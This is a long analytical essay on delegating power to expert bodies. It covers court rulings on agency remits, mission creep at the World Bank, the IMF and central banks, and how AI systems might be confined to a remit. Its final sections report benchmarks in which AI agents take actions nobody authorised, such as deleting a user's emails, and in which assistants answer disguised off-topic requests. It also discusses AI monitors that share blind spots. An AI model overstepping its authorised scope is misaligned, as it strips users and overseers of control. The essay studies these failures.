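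The other rule required staff to be vaccinated at hospitals and care homes that receive money from Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurance programmes. According to Justia's *Biden v. Missouri* (2022), the majority found that the rule fell within the health secretary's power to make regulations for running those programmes, which includes protecting patients. The majority called it a "straightforward and predictable example" of the health and safety regulations that Congress had authorised, according to the AMA's *Vaccine requirement upheld, but only in health care facilities*. Justice Clarence Thomas argued in dissent that the government had pieced its case together from minor provisions, none of which specifically authorised a vaccine mandate.

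The same court considered similar measures against the same disease on the same day, and the health department won while the workplace regulator lost. The outcomes may reflect differences between the rules as well as the agencies' expertise. OSHA's rule covered 84 million workers and bound their employers directly, while the health secretary's covered about 10 million and was a condition of receiving federal money. Only two of the nine justices, Roberts and Brett Kavanaugh, distinguished between the rules, so any difference in expertise can have changed at most two votes.

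### Power stations and the electricity grid

The Clean Air Act tells the Environmental Protection Agency to base its limits for existing power plants on the "best system of emission reduction". In 2015 the agency decided that this system could include producing less electricity from coal and more from gas, wind and sunlight. It expected coal's share of American electricity to fall from 38% in 2014 to 27% in 2030.

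The court ruled in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), again by six votes to three, that the agency could not do this without clearer permission from Congress. Roberts argued that Congress would be unlikely to give a policy judgment to an agency with no comparative expertise in it. He cited the agency's admission that understanding trends in electricity transmission and storage took expertise it had not traditionally needed. Justice Elena Kagan replied that reducing pollution from power plants was central to the agency's work, whereas in the earlier cases an agency had strayed from its field.

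The agency admitted its lack of expertise while asking for money, which shows that such a lack can be temporary. If Congress had paid for enough grid engineers, Roberts could not have made this argument.

### Who is the expert on the law?

The Supreme Court abolished *Chevron* deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), a case about whether herring fishermen had to pay for government observers on their boats. Judges must now decide for themselves what an ambiguous law means, though an agency can still try to persuade them. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that agencies have "no special competence in resolving statutory ambiguities" and that courts do. He was applying the argument from expertise to interpretation itself, treating judges as the specialists. Justice Kagan objected that many ambiguities are really scientific. For example, a judge might have to decide when a chain of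 amino acids is long enough to count as a "protein" under drug law.

*Loper Bright* did not end deference on matters of fact. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the court reviewed a federal board's approval of an 88-mile railway to carry oil out of a valley in Utah. A lower court had faulted the board for not studying the environmental effects of drilling and refining the extra oil. All eight justices who took part disagreed with the lower court, although three of them gave different reasons from the majority's. The majority told courts to defer to agencies on how far such studies should go, and noted that the board had no power to regulate drilling or refining. Because its powers were limited in this way, the board did not have to study those effects, even though it might well have been able to estimate them.

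### The World Health Organization's question

International bodies face a similar limit. In 1993 the World Health Organization asked the International Court of Justice whether a state that used nuclear weapons in war would breach international law, given the effects on health and the environment. In 1996 the court voted eleven to three not to answer.

The International Court of Justice accepted that the World Health Organization could study the health effects of nuclear weapons and prepare to treat victims. But it declined to answer the organisation's question about whether using the weapons was lawful, because the organisation's work would be the same either way. The court relied on the principle of speciality, under which an international organisation has only the powers that states gave it to promote particular common interests. Other parts of the United Nations dealt with peace and disarmament.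 On the same day, the court answered a similar question from the UN General Assembly, which can discuss almost any international matter.

The organisation's supporters replied that no health service could cope with a nuclear war, so prevention was the only effective medical response, and the law might help with prevention. This is a serious argument, but it resembles the case for letting a water authority set farm policy. Each relies on a real connection between two fields to justify widening a body's remit.

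The principle of speciality applies regardless of how much a body knows. The judges asked what states had entrusted to the World Health Organization, so hiring excellent international lawyers would not have changed the answer. The principle could therefore limit even a delegate that was expert in everything, provided that its creators gave it a special purpose.

### When the delegate has no missing expertise

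In the American rulings, judges infer that a legislature probably did not put a body in charge of something the body knows little about. This inference was never very strong. Agencies can hire experts, judges may misjudge what an agency knows, and legislators sometimes give a task to an unsuitable body because it is politically convenient. The inference has no basis when the delegate is general-purpose, because it depends on the delegate's knowledge being narrow. For example, if such a delegate managed water and imposed a levy on fertiliser, farmers challenging the levy could not argue that parliament would never have entrusted food prices to a body that doesn't understand them.

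The farmers would have other arguments, because none of the rulings relied on missing expertise alone. They could point to the text, as lawyers did in every case. They could also argue from history and from the importance of the question, as the court did.

| Ruling | History | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| *Gonzales v. Oregon* | States had traditionally regulated medicine | The country was debating assisted suicide |
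| *King v. Burwell* | Not a main ground | Credits cost billions of dollars a year and affected insurance prices for millions of people |
| *National Federation of Independent Business* | OSHA had issued no comparable public health rule in half a century | The rule covered 84 million workers |
| *West Virginia v. EPA* | Earlier rules had mostly made individual plants run more cleanly | The plan would have changed how the country produced electricity |

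Under the major questions doctrine, Congress must speak clearly if it wants an agency to decide matters of great economic or political significance. In the OSHA case, Justice Neil Gorsuch explained that the doctrine keeps such decisions with elected representatives, a reason unrelated to what an agency knows.

An American president has the whole executive branch to advise him, so it is hard to argue that a subject is outside his expertise, but courts can still limit his power on other grounds. President Trump imposed tariffs on most countries under a 1977 law that lets presidents "regulate" imports in an emergency. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the law did not authorise tariffs. Chief Justice Roberts relied on the text and on the fact that no earlier president had used the law this way. Three justices in the majority thought that ordinary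 interpretation was enough without the major questions doctrine. Justice Kavanaugh argued in dissent that tariffs are a traditional way of regulating imports.

Courts can therefore limit a delegate without showing that it is ignorant, but their other grounds for doing so would each work less well against an AI system. To limit the system with a clear statute, legislators who could once draft loosely would have to foresee the powers it might claim. Courts could not at first object that the system had departed from past practice, because a new system has none. Later, past practice could support the system's claims if officials had let it take on a little more each year. Courts can cite the importance of a question to block large steps more easily than small ones. An AI system that manages water might never impose a national levy, but make thousands of decisions about drains, wells and building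 permits that together amounted to a farm policy.

Judges might also lose the advantage that Roberts claimed for them in *Loper Bright*. If an AI system interpreted statutes more accurately than judges did, his argument from special competence would favour the system. But Roberts also argued that American law gives courts the job of interpreting statutes. That argument would still hold, because it depends on the judges' office and not on their skill.

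All these grounds assume that judges can find out what the delegate has done and make it stop. Rost argues that such checks tend to fail together when a delegate is far more capable than its overseers. A central bank's reasoning may be hard to follow, but legislators can still question its governor and refuse to reappoint her. People might be unable to follow a radically superior system's reasoning, judge its answers or enforce a penalty against it, all because of the same gap in ability.

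### Borrowing the rules for agencies

Administrative law, which governs public agencies, may still offer useful models. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) proposes adapting it to decisions about AI that people might delegate to AI systems. Caputo sees the same two difficulties with agencies and AI systems: they know more than their overseers, and they may have somewhat different goals.

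Caputo draws several rules from how legislatures and courts handle agencies.

- People should delegate for specific, limited purposes and state a principle to guide the decisions. Some matters, such as military uses of autonomous AI, might always need significant human control.
- The system should have to give its real reasons and follow a set procedure.
- People affected by a decision should have a chance to comment, and the system should have to respond to them.

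One of Caputo's examples is how an AI company decides when a new model is risky enough to need a full safety evaluation. An AI system could do the research and propose a threshold under clear guidance, and an accountable person could make the final decision. He also suggests that AI systems could help companies decide where to concentrate their safety testing, with human approval for large changes.

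The requirement to give reasons is probably the most useful of these ideas, because it lets people catch some mistakes without being experts. In a 1983 case that Caputo cites, the Supreme Court reviewed an agency's decision to scrap a rule requiring cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts. The agency thought that carmakers would fit belts that drivers could detach, which might save few lives. The judges didn't need to know crash engineering to notice that the agency had never considered requiring airbags alone.

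Caputo hopes researchers will be able to inspect an AI system's reasoning more thoroughly than anyone can inspect an official's. That would let courts check whether the system's stated reasons are the real ones. Without that check, a capable system could write a complete and convincing justification for a decision it had made on other grounds.

The analogy is also weak because much of administrative law relies on people outside the agency being expert in other areas. Caputo describes agencies as more expert than legislatures and courts within their own domains. But when an agency invites comments on a proposed rule, carmakers, insurers and other agencies, for example, point out errors that a judge would miss. If a water system were better than every commenter at analysing the evidence, fewer comments would expose its mistakes and judges would have less help, although farmers could still supply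 information about their own fields that it lacked. Caputo calls his analysis preliminary and accepts that administrative law will not fit every problem.

### Many specialised systems from one model

A government might try to restore the old division of power by appointing separate AI systems for water, farming and tax. The simplest way would be to copy one general model and give each copy its own instructions, records and powers.

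These copies would have specialised jobs but not specialised abilities. The water system could do the tax system's work as soon as someone gave it the tax records, so a lack of skill would no longer confine it to managing water. The arrangement would be closer to Madison's separation of powers than to the division among human ministries, because it would rely on separate offices rather than separate skills. Developers could instead try to remove the unwanted skills.

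AI systems could still contest one another's claims, and might do so better than ministries. The tax system could check the water system's whole forecast of food prices in minutes. But Madison also relied on personal motives. Officials defend their ministry because their careers and reputations depend on it. AI systems might have no such motive unless developers trained or instructed them to protect their remits. A system that protected its remit too strongly could become hard to correct.

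Copies of one model are also likely to make the same mistakes. Suppose three systems review every attempt by a fourth to widen its powers, and each misses 20% of the unjustified attempts. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss the same attempt only 0.8% of the time. Now suppose a flaw in the shared model makes all three miss the same 10% of these attempts, and their other mistakes are independent. Each reviewer still misses 20% overall, but all three now miss about 10% together, so the government would be about 13 times as likely to overlook an unjustified attempt.

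Rost suggests that several systems with different objectives could check one another, though he does not analyse this in detail. Using models from rival companies would also help, because no single company could then alter every department's system with one update, but it would not make the models' mistakes independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared many models and found that on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Choosing at random among the wrong answers to a four-option question would produce a match only a third of the time. The more accurate models tended to make similar mistakes even when different companies had developed them, so the systems a government would most want to appoint may be among the least independent.

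## Case histories of expert bodies that widened their missions

National courts rarely hear cases against the World Bank or the International Monetary Fund (IMF), and judges usually give central banks wide discretion. The histories of these bodies show how far experts can extend their work when courts mostly stay out of it. All of them rely heavily on economists, and all have undergone mission expansion, meaning growth in a delegate's work beyond its original remit, whether or not anyone authorised it. Critics call this "mission creep".

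### The World Bank

At Bretton Woods in 1944, forty-four governments agreed to set up the World Bank. Its purpose under its Articles of Agreement was to assist "reconstruction and development" by encouraging investment. It had to lend for specific projects except in special circumstances. The Articles also forbade it to interfere in a member's political affairs and allowed its officers to weigh only economic considerations.

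The World Bank's first loan, in 1947, helped France rebuild. Its early loans to poorer countries mostly paid for power stations, railways and roads. Robert McNamara, who became president in 1968, argued that growth was not reaching the poorest people, and he moved the Bank into small farms, schools, health and family planning. In 1980 the Bank began lending to governments in return for changes in their economic policies. In 1996 its president, James Wolfensohn, denounced the "cancer of corruption", a subject the Bank had mostly avoided as political.

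The Bank needed no new Articles for any of this, because "development" was already in them and economists kept finding more things that development depended on. The ban on politics was a firmer limit, but the Bank's general counsel, Ibrahim Shihata, narrowed it in 1990 by advising that the Bank could work on how well a country was governed where this had significant and direct economic effects. Corruption clearly has such effects, since a bribe raises the price of a road, but much else that governments do has them too.

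Disagreement among the governments that own the Bank made it harder to refuse new work. Carnegie Endowment (1999) blamed the growing number of goals partly on weak governance and partly on the lack of consensus about the Bank's basic mission. When governments cannot agree on which goals to drop, they may find it easier to accept them all.

*The World Bank's Mission Creep* (Foreign Affairs, 2001), by Jessica Einhorn, a former managing director of the Bank, popularised the complaint that the Bank had expanded beyond its mission. Global Policy Forum quotes her as saying that the Bank had replaced its "operational mission" with "an unachievable vision" of conquering poverty. She argued that its work had become so complex that it "strains credulity to portray the bank as a manageable organization". According to IDEAs, by 2006 she wanted the Bank to close its main lending arm and concentrate on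 countries that private lenders would not serve.

The Bank knew little about medicine or schooling when it entered those fields, but it could hire specialists, so its ignorance slowed its expansion and made it more expensive but did not prevent it. Einhorn's complaint points to a different human limit, that managers cannot properly supervise specialists in dozens of fields. That limit seems to have made the Bank worse at its work before it stopped the Bank from taking on more.

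Some of the expansion was worthwhile. In 1974 the Bank joined the World Health Organization and others in a campaign against river blindness in West Africa. Flies that breed in fast-flowing rivers spread the disease, and people had abandoned fertile valleys to escape it. By 2002 the campaign had prevented an estimated 600,000 cases of blindness and made 25 million hectares safe to farm. Lending for irrigation there while ignoring the flies would have wasted the money. The Bank mainly helped to raise funds and left the medicine to the World Health Organization, an arrangement close to the collaboration Ballantyne recommends for questions that span several fields.

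An expert body that widens its mission can meet political opposition, as the World Bank did over its climate work. According to The Nation (Thailand)'s *World Bank drops climate lending target amid US pressure*, the Bank raised its target for the share of lending with climate benefits from 28% to 35% in 2020 and later to 45%. It exceeded the target in the 2025 financial year, with 48% of its financing, or $50.8 billion. In April 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, called for "jettisoning" the target in the *Secretary Bessent IMFC-DC Statement*, arguing that it distorted decisions and drew the Bank away from reducing poverty.

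Most of the Bank's board disagreed with him. The Straits Times' *World Bank to abandon goal to devote 45 pct of lending resources* reports that directors representing France and 18 other shareholders signed a letter in October 2025 supporting the climate work. The directors for the United States, Russia, Kuwait and Saudi Arabia declined to sign, and those for India and Japan abstained. The Bank still retired the target in June 2026, but it extended its climate plan after what Down To Earth's *World Bank drops 45 per cent climate finance target* describes as negotiations among shareholders. The largest shareholder had succeeded in removing the target, but climate lending may not change much, since the Bank says that borrowers still ask for it.

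Neither the Bank's skill nor its Articles decided this dispute. The Bank already put almost half its lending into such projects, so it could evidently carry them out. Bessent appealed to the core mission, but he also wanted the Bank to do more on nuclear power and critical minerals, which the word "development" can cover as easily as flood defences.

### The IMF and "macrocritical" problems

The same conference created the IMF to promote monetary cooperation and lend temporarily to members that could not meet their foreign payments. After the system of fixed exchange rates collapsed in the 1970s, governments amended the Fund's Articles to have it oversee members' exchange rate policies, work the Fund calls surveillance. They told it to respect members' "domestic social and political policies" while doing so. In 2012 the Fund's board adopted a decision on surveillance that named four core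 areas: exchange rates, monetary policy, government budgets and the financial sector.

The political scientists Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore argued in *Rules for the World* (2004) that the International Monetary Fund's expertise drove much of its early expansion. In the 1950s the Fund's economists built models that traced a country's foreign deficit to credit and spending at home. These models gave the Fund a reason to ask borrowers to cut spending. When a programme failed, the staff looked for further causes inside the country, such as loss-making state companies or poor tax collection, and asked for changes there too.

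The International Monetary Fund's failures became reasons for it to do more. This is a problem for the argument from narrow competence, which implies that experts who do badly outside their field will lose their following. Borrowers could not easily refuse the Fund's conditions, because they came to it when they were short of money. During the Asian financial crisis, Indonesia's programme reached about 140 structural conditions, by the economist Morris Goldstein's count. One of them ended a clove monopoly that a son of President Suharto controlled.

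Critics such as the economist Martin Feldstein objected that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) was using the Asian financial crisis to remake whole economies. In 2002 the IMF's board adopted guidelines that limited loan conditions to those critical for a programme's success. Five years later the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office found that the number of conditions had hardly fallen, although they had moved closer to the IMF's core areas.

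The IMF took up climate change in a similar way. According to *The IMF and the Green Transition*, Christine Lagarde, then the Fund's managing director, said in 2015 that climate issues were "macro-critical", meaning important enough to affect a whole economy, and therefore within the Fund's remit. The Fund adopted a climate strategy in 2021. The evaluation office's *Surveillance* reports that the strategy identified 60 countries as especially vulnerable to climate change and described managing the move to cleaner energy as a macro-critical challenge "for almost every IMF member". In 2022 the Fund opened a trust that makes long-term loans for purposes such as addressing climate change and preparing for pandemics.

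By then the IMF had strategies for governance, social spending, digital money and gender as well. Its evaluation office's *The Evolving Application of the IMF's Mandate* (2024) lists health, inequality and demographics among the other subjects the board had endorsed. It calls this "a living list", and the Fund was already adding artificial intelligence and industrial policy to it. *Enhancing Clarity of Principles for Engagement* notes that the five strategies did not change the legal framework for surveillance.

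Defenders say that the mandate never grew and that economists learned more about what makes an economy stable. This argument is often convincing. In 2017, Hurricane Maria did damage worth more than twice Dominica's annual output, and any forecast of the island's debts that ignored storms would have been badly wrong. The Center for Global Development's *For the Bretton Woods Institutions, "Staying True" Cannot Mean Standing Still* makes the general point in its title.

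A test of whether something affects the economy excludes very little, and it does not require the International Monetary Fund to be better at the subject than whoever handles it now. The principle of speciality, which the International Court of Justice applied to the World Health Organization, is stricter on this point.

In April 2025, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent criticized the IMF partly for lacking expertise. In his *Statement by Mr. Bessent* (2025), he accused the Fund of "trying to develop expertise in nearly all global issues" and overburdening its staff. In a speech that week, published as *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent Remarks before the Institute of International Finance*, he added that work on climate, gender and social issues was crowding out critical economic work. The IMF's own *Statement by the Managing Director on the IEO Evaluation* (2024) partly supports him. It reports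 that the Fund's budget stayed flat in real terms from 2003 to 2023, and that the Fund covered the newer work by moving resources, finding savings and having staff work overtime.

Yet the climate work seems to have been competent. The evaluation office's *The IMF and Climate Change* (2026) found that the advice was of good quality and responded to demand from members. The two judgments are compatible, since even good advice on climate can not be worth giving if it takes time away from exchange rates. The Fund also seems to have added climate without changing the rest of its work much. Bretton Woods Project's *New Independent Evaluation Office report calls for stronger integration of climate* (2026) criticises the Fund because some of its programmes, including Argentina's, still rely on extracting fossil fuels.

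IMF members are divided over climate work. Those holding about a third of the quotas, which largely determine voting power, want less of it and a narrower reading of the mandate. However, the IMF's *Summing Up of the Executive Board Discussion* records that most directors saw room to strengthen the new approach to climate. The Fund has been reviewing its surveillance in 2026, and Bessent welcomed early signs that it would narrow the scope of that surveillance. As at the Bank, resistance came about a decade after the expansion began, from members with enough votes and money to influence the institution.

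How much power the Fund gained is less clear. A country that needs a loan may accept conditions because it has no alternative, whatever it thinks of the Fund's expertise. Rich countries can ignore the Fund's advice, and the Atlantic Council's *The IMF’s policy advice needs a louder voice* suggests that the larger members have taken too little notice of it even on core subjects such as government debt. The wider range of subjects the Fund covers is therefore only moderate evidence that people let experts rule outside their field.

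### Central banks, climate and inequality

In *Unelected Power* (2018), Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, proposes several conditions under which a democracy may safely hand power to officials whom voters cannot remove.

- Legislators can state the goal clearly enough to check whether the agency has met it.
- The public's preferences about that goal are reasonably stable.
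- Elected politicians would find it hard to keep their promises if they ran the policy themselves.
- People can expect the agency's tools to work, and there are experts outside the agency who can judge its performance.
- The agency does not have to make big choices about society's values or about who gains and who loses.

Keeping inflation low meets these conditions fairly well. Politicians are tempted to cut interest rates before an election, and anyone can look up the inflation rate. Reducing inequality meets them much less well, because people disagree about how much inequality is too much, and the aim is to change who has what. Tucker accepted that interest rates also affect savers and borrowers differently, but he was concerned about agencies that have to choose such effects as a goal.

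None of his conditions requires the agency to be ignorant of other fields, so they could apply to an AI system too. But the fourth would be hard to meet if no outside expert knew enough to judge the system.

Central bankers began to discuss climate change because storms, droughts and new carbon rules can leave borrowers unable to repay their loans. The US Federal Reserve approached the subject cautiously. A 1977 law requires it to pursue maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates, and does not mention the climate. In 2020 the Fed joined an international network of central banks working on climate risk. In 2023 it had the six largest American banks estimate how climate change might affect their loans. But in January of that year its chair, Jerome Powell, said the Fed would not be a "climate policymaker", and that using its tools to promote a greener economy would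 be wrong without explicit legislation.

Politicians were closely watching the Federal Reserve's work on climate risk. In 2022 Sarah Bloom Raskin, President Biden's nominee to oversee banks at the Fed, withdrew after a senator from coal-producing West Virginia opposed her views on the subject. In January 2025, three days before President Trump took office, the Fed left the Network for Greening the Financial System, an international group of central banks and regulators, saying the group's work had grown beyond the Fed's mandate. That may be the real reason, but the mandate had not changed since the Fed joined. In October 2025 the Fed also withdrew its climate guidance for large banks.

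The EU's treaties make price stability the main aim of the European Central Bank (ECB), but also require it to support the Union's general economic policies where this does not endanger stable prices. The Union's goals include protecting the environment and promoting social justice. In 2022 the ECB began to favour companies with better climate records when it bought corporate bonds. This policy lost its effect as the bank stopped buying bonds. In 2025 it announced that from the second half of 2026 it would take climate risk into account when valuing some of the bonds that banks pledge to borrow from it.

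Both central banks employ hundreds of economists with similar training, so a difference in skill is unlikely to explain why the ECB did more. The ECB has a broader mandate and operates where politics are friendlier to climate policy. Both differences favour more action, so comparing the two banks cannot show which matters more. Favouring greener companies also comes closer to choosing winners and losers, which Tucker wanted to leave to elected politicians.

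The Fed also addressed inequality. In 2020 it described maximum employment as a "broad-based and inclusive goal" and said it would respond to shortfalls in employment, suggesting that it would let a strong job market run longer. Inflation then rose to its highest level in forty years, and in 2025 the Fed dropped the emphasis on shortfalls. Kevin Warsh criticised the Fed's ventures into climate and inclusion that year, and Trump chose him to lead it in January 2026.

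The Fed's economists know a great deal about inequality, but the Fed's main tool is an interest rate that applies to the whole country. It cannot set a lower rate for poor families or tax rich ones. Limits on the tools they can use have probably confined central banks more reliably than any gap in their knowledge.

### How a superintelligent authority's remit would grow

Rost argues that a superintelligent authority's remit would grow through willing legislatures, crises and fuzzy boundaries, and he proposes a remedy for each. The human cases suggest how well these remedies might work.

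One proposed way to stop legislatures from giving expert bodies more and more power is a constitution that is hard to amend. Britain made a small transfer of this kind in 2021, when the government added support for the move to net-zero emissions to the Bank of England's remit. The Bank then adjusted its bond purchases. A constitution could require a very large majority for such a step. But amending the charter of the World Bank or the IMF already takes 85% of the votes, and both bodies expanded their missions without an amendment. A charter that is hard to amend limits expansion only if its wording is narrow enough that a wider mission would require an amendment.

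For crises, Rost recommends rules agreed in advance. Tucker also wanted legislators to decide beforehand what an agency should do when it reaches the limit of its powers in an emergency. The ECB's response in 2012 to investors' fears that the euro would break up shows why. Its president, Mario Draghi, promised to do "whatever it takes" within the bank's mandate to preserve the euro, and the bank then announced that it could buy unlimited amounts of some governments' bonds. Critics thought this went beyond monetary policy. The fears subsided before the bank had bought any bonds, and the EU's highest court approved the plan in 2015.

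Rost's own example is the Roman dictator, who could be appointed in an emergency, but only for six months and only to preserve the existing constitution. Cincinnatus reportedly resolved a military crisis in sixteen days in 458 BC and resigned at once. Rost adds that such limits depended on a community able to enforce them, and that emergency powers in the twentieth century tended to persist. Some are withdrawn, however. In 2020 the Fed lent to cities and medium-sized companies in ways it never had before, and at the end of the year Congress took back the unspent money behind these programmes and stopped the Fed from restarting them on the same terms.

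The IMF's use of "macrocritical" shows how far an expert body can stretch vague limits on its mission. Rost would have an independent body rule on where such limits lie. He describes an EU procedure that lets national parliaments object that a proposed law should be made at the national level. In 2012, twelve parliaments objected to a proposal on the right to strike, and the European Commission withdrew it. The Commission attributed the withdrawal to a lack of support among governments. It could legally have gone ahead despite the parliaments' objections, so an adjudicator would need the power to make binding rulings.

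Rost is more hopeful about better institutions limiting a system's scope than about them solving the problems of domination and of government whose reasoning citizens cannot follow. He thinks those problems will require new political theory. A good argument for this distinction is that checking whether a system has exceeded its scope takes much less ability than checking whether its policy is wise. A judge can recognise that a fertiliser levy is a tax without being able to forecast its effects.

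His conclusion depends on enforcement, though. Rost accepts that the limits would have to hold against a delegate that could demonstrate the benefits of exceeding them, which leads back to whether it would accept correction at all. He treats that as an unsolved technical problem. (Whether present AI systems keep to written limits is a question for experiments.)

### A water authority that keeps growing

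An invented example shows why a general-purpose delegate would be under more pressure to expand than the World Bank was. Suppose a human water authority is 10 points better at managing drinking water than whoever does it now. Its advantage falls by 4 points with each step away from its field, and the disruption from every takeover cancels 1 point of the benefit. A general-purpose delegate starts with the same advantage but keeps it in every field.

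| Field | Human authority's advantage | Net gain if the human authority takes over | Net gain if the general-purpose delegate takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drinking water | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Farm drainage | 6 | 5 | 9 |
| Farm prices | 2 | 1 | 9 |
| Income tax | −2 | −3 | 9 |

A country that delegated tasks only when it gained by doing so would stop giving them to the human authority before it reached income tax, but it would find no such stopping point for the general-purpose delegate. Real expert bodies have less clear limits because they can hire new experts, and their presidents and shareholders may push them to expand past the point where they do any good. Einhorn thought this had happened to the World Bank. Staff shortages also slow the expansion of human institutions, as they did at the IMF, whereas a developer can run more copies of an AI system.

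A binding rule could limit either delegate to drinking water. The country would give up 6 points by keeping the human authority out of drainage and farm prices, and 27 by keeping the general-purpose delegate out of the other three fields. Those points might represent cheaper food or fewer sick children, and this is the best case for expansion. Every year, people who defend the rule would have to explain why nobody should get those benefits.

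They could answer that people also lose something when they stop running part of their own affairs. If people lost 2 points of self-government with each transfer, the human authority would stop expanding one step earlier, after farm drainage. The general-purpose delegate would still bring a net gain of 7 points in every field. A fixed loss would stop the delegate's expansion only if it exceeded 9 points per field.

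The loss might also grow as people have less left to govern. Suppose the first transfer removes 1 point of self-government, the second 3, the third 5, and so on. The delegate's net gain of 9 points from each transfer would exceed the loss for the first four transfers, equal it on the fifth and be smaller than it from the sixth onward. But a parliament that judged each transfer separately might count a loss of only 1 point each time and keep delegating. After *n* transfers, the country would have gained 9*n* points and lost *n*² points of self-government. By the ninth, it would be no better off than before it delegated anything, even though every vote had seemed to bring a gain of 8.

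## Tests of whether written instructions hold AI systems to a remit

AI systems usually receive their mandates as text. A company writes standing instructions, called a system prompt, and users then add their own requests. The leading developers also publish general rules on how their models should treat such instructions.

OpenAI's Model Spec, the rules for its models, tells them to work within an agreed scope of autonomy when they carry out tasks for someone. The scope covers which sub-goals a model may pursue, which tools and side effects are acceptable, and when it should stop and ask. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models says that a good professional does only what others have asked for and authorised. It also lets Claude use its judgement in situations its instructions don't cover. For example, if a company sets Claude up to support one software product and a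 customer asks a general programming question, Claude can usually help, because the company would probably want it to.

This is sensible at a help desk, but it leaves the model to decide how far its remit goes. Publishing a rule also doesn't guarantee a model will follow it, so researchers have begun to measure how often models stay within their instructions.

### Questions outside the remit

In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) wrote system prompts for 21 single-purpose assistants, including one for bank customers and one that schedules medical appointments. Each prompt described the assistant's role, listed what it should and should not answer, and gave it a stock reply for everything else. The researchers ran these assistants on 20 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and also tested six closed models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

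Each assistant received questions within its remit and exam questions on unrelated subjects. It also received versions of the exam questions that another AI model had rewritten to look like part of the assistant's job. For example, the scheduling assistant might receive an algebra problem rewritten as a puzzle about clinic times.

A model's score combines the share of proper questions it accepted with the share of off-topic questions it refused. Llama-3.3 70B accepted 99.62% of proper questions. It refused 69.73% of the plain off-topic questions and 4.21% of the disguised ones, an average of 36.97%. The score is the harmonic mean of 99.62 and 36.97:

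2 × 99.62 × 36.97 / (99.62 + 36.97) = 53.93

An ordinary average would be 68.30. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower of the two figures, and it would be zero for a model that answered everything.

| Model | Proper questions accepted | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised questions refused | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% | 97.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% | 97.1 |
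| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% | 89.0 |
| Mistral 24B | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% | 80.0 |
| Qwen-3 235B | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% | 77.8 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% | 53.9 |

Qwen-3 235B refused nearly every plain off-topic question but fewer than a third of the disguised ones, so it kept to its remit mainly when the boundary was obvious. Mistral 24B did better on disguised questions but turned away about a quarter of the people it was supposed to help. The two best closed models did well on everything. This suggests developers can train models to resist disguised questions, but the results are from 2025 and cover only one way of disguising them.

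Answering one off-topic question made a model more likely to answer others. As a human resources assistant, Llama-3.3 70B normally refused 99.6% of plain off-topic questions, but it refused only 53.0% of them after answering a disguised one in the same conversation.

Lei and colleagues treat answering an algebra problem, though harmless in itself, as a sign that the company has lost control of its assistant. Public bodies would face a difficulty similar to the disguised questions in their tests even if nobody were trying to deceive them. Most questions about farming can be phrased as questions about water, and a minister who wanted advice on fertiliser prices from a water authority's AI system might phrase the request that way in good faith.

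### Actions that nobody authorised

Suppose a woman asks an AI agent which of her emails she could archive or delete. The agent gives her a list, but it has already archived several conversations and deleted a few promotions. She has lost nothing important, but she asked only for advice.

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to introduce AuthorizationBench, which tests whether agents do more than their users authorised. The researchers developed 286 tasks from 44 documented cases of real agents overstepping their instructions. For each task, they recorded the instruction, what would count as finishing, and which actions would exceed the instruction. The agent was technically able to take those actions but never needed them to finish the job. Four models attempted every task at two levels of reasoning effort and in three software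 frameworks, for a total of 6,864 runs.

The agents took an out-of-scope action in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations of model, effort and framework. Among completed runs the rate was 19.1%, so checking whether an agent had finished its work would not have revealed these actions.

Safety tests usually measure harm, and many also include an attacker, but agents overstepped their remit without either. In 91 pairs of tasks that differed mainly in whether the out-of-scope action would cause direct harm, such as a privacy breach, agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs when it would and 20.8% when it would not. That gap could be due to chance. In another 87 pairs, agents overstepped in 17.6% of runs when they met a malicious text that urged or falsely authorised the action, and in 23.5% when they met only an ordinary pressure, such as a vague instruction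 or an approved procedure with tedious extra steps.

The researchers also ran 30 tasks three times with each of the 24 combinations. In 24.3% of these 720 cases, the agent overstepped in at least one of the three runs. If every run had carried an independent 19.2% chance of overstepping, the figure would have been about 47%. An agent that oversteps on a task therefore tends to do so again when it repeats that task. Developers would probably find such a weakness by running a task a few times, but only on the tasks they thought to try.

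Zhang and colleagues conclude that a user can expect an agent to overstep on one in five delegated tasks. This rate is probably too high for everyday use, because they built the tasks from known failures and put some pressure on the agent in each. But the benchmark counts only the out-of-scope actions listed for each task, so it may miss others. It also limits each run to about five minutes, and an agent that works for days would have more chances to overstep.

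### When leaving something out seems worse than doing too much

A customer who asks a banking agent for her current account balance needs one piece of information, but the agent may also look up her savings, recent purchases and bank cards. *OVERACT* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) offers a simple explanation based on the consequences of two kinds of mistake.

Let *p* be the chance that the request really requires a particular tool, such as the one that looks up savings. Let *m* be the cost of missing a tool that was necessary, and *u* the cost of using one that wasn't. Using the tool has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*u*, because it is a mistake only if the request didn't require it. Leaving it out has an expected cost of *pm*. An agent that wants to keep costs down should use the tool when

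*pm* > (1 − *p*)*u*

Adding *pu* to both sides gives *p*(*m* + *u*) > *u*, so the agent should use the tool when *p* is greater than *u*/(*m* + *u*). If *r* is the ratio *m*/*u*, this threshold equals 1/(1 + *r*).

The threshold is 50% if the two mistakes are equally bad. It falls to 10% if missing something is nine times as bad as doing something unnecessary, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The invented probabilities below illustrate the effect for a precise request ("What is my current account balance?") and a vague one ("How are my finances?").

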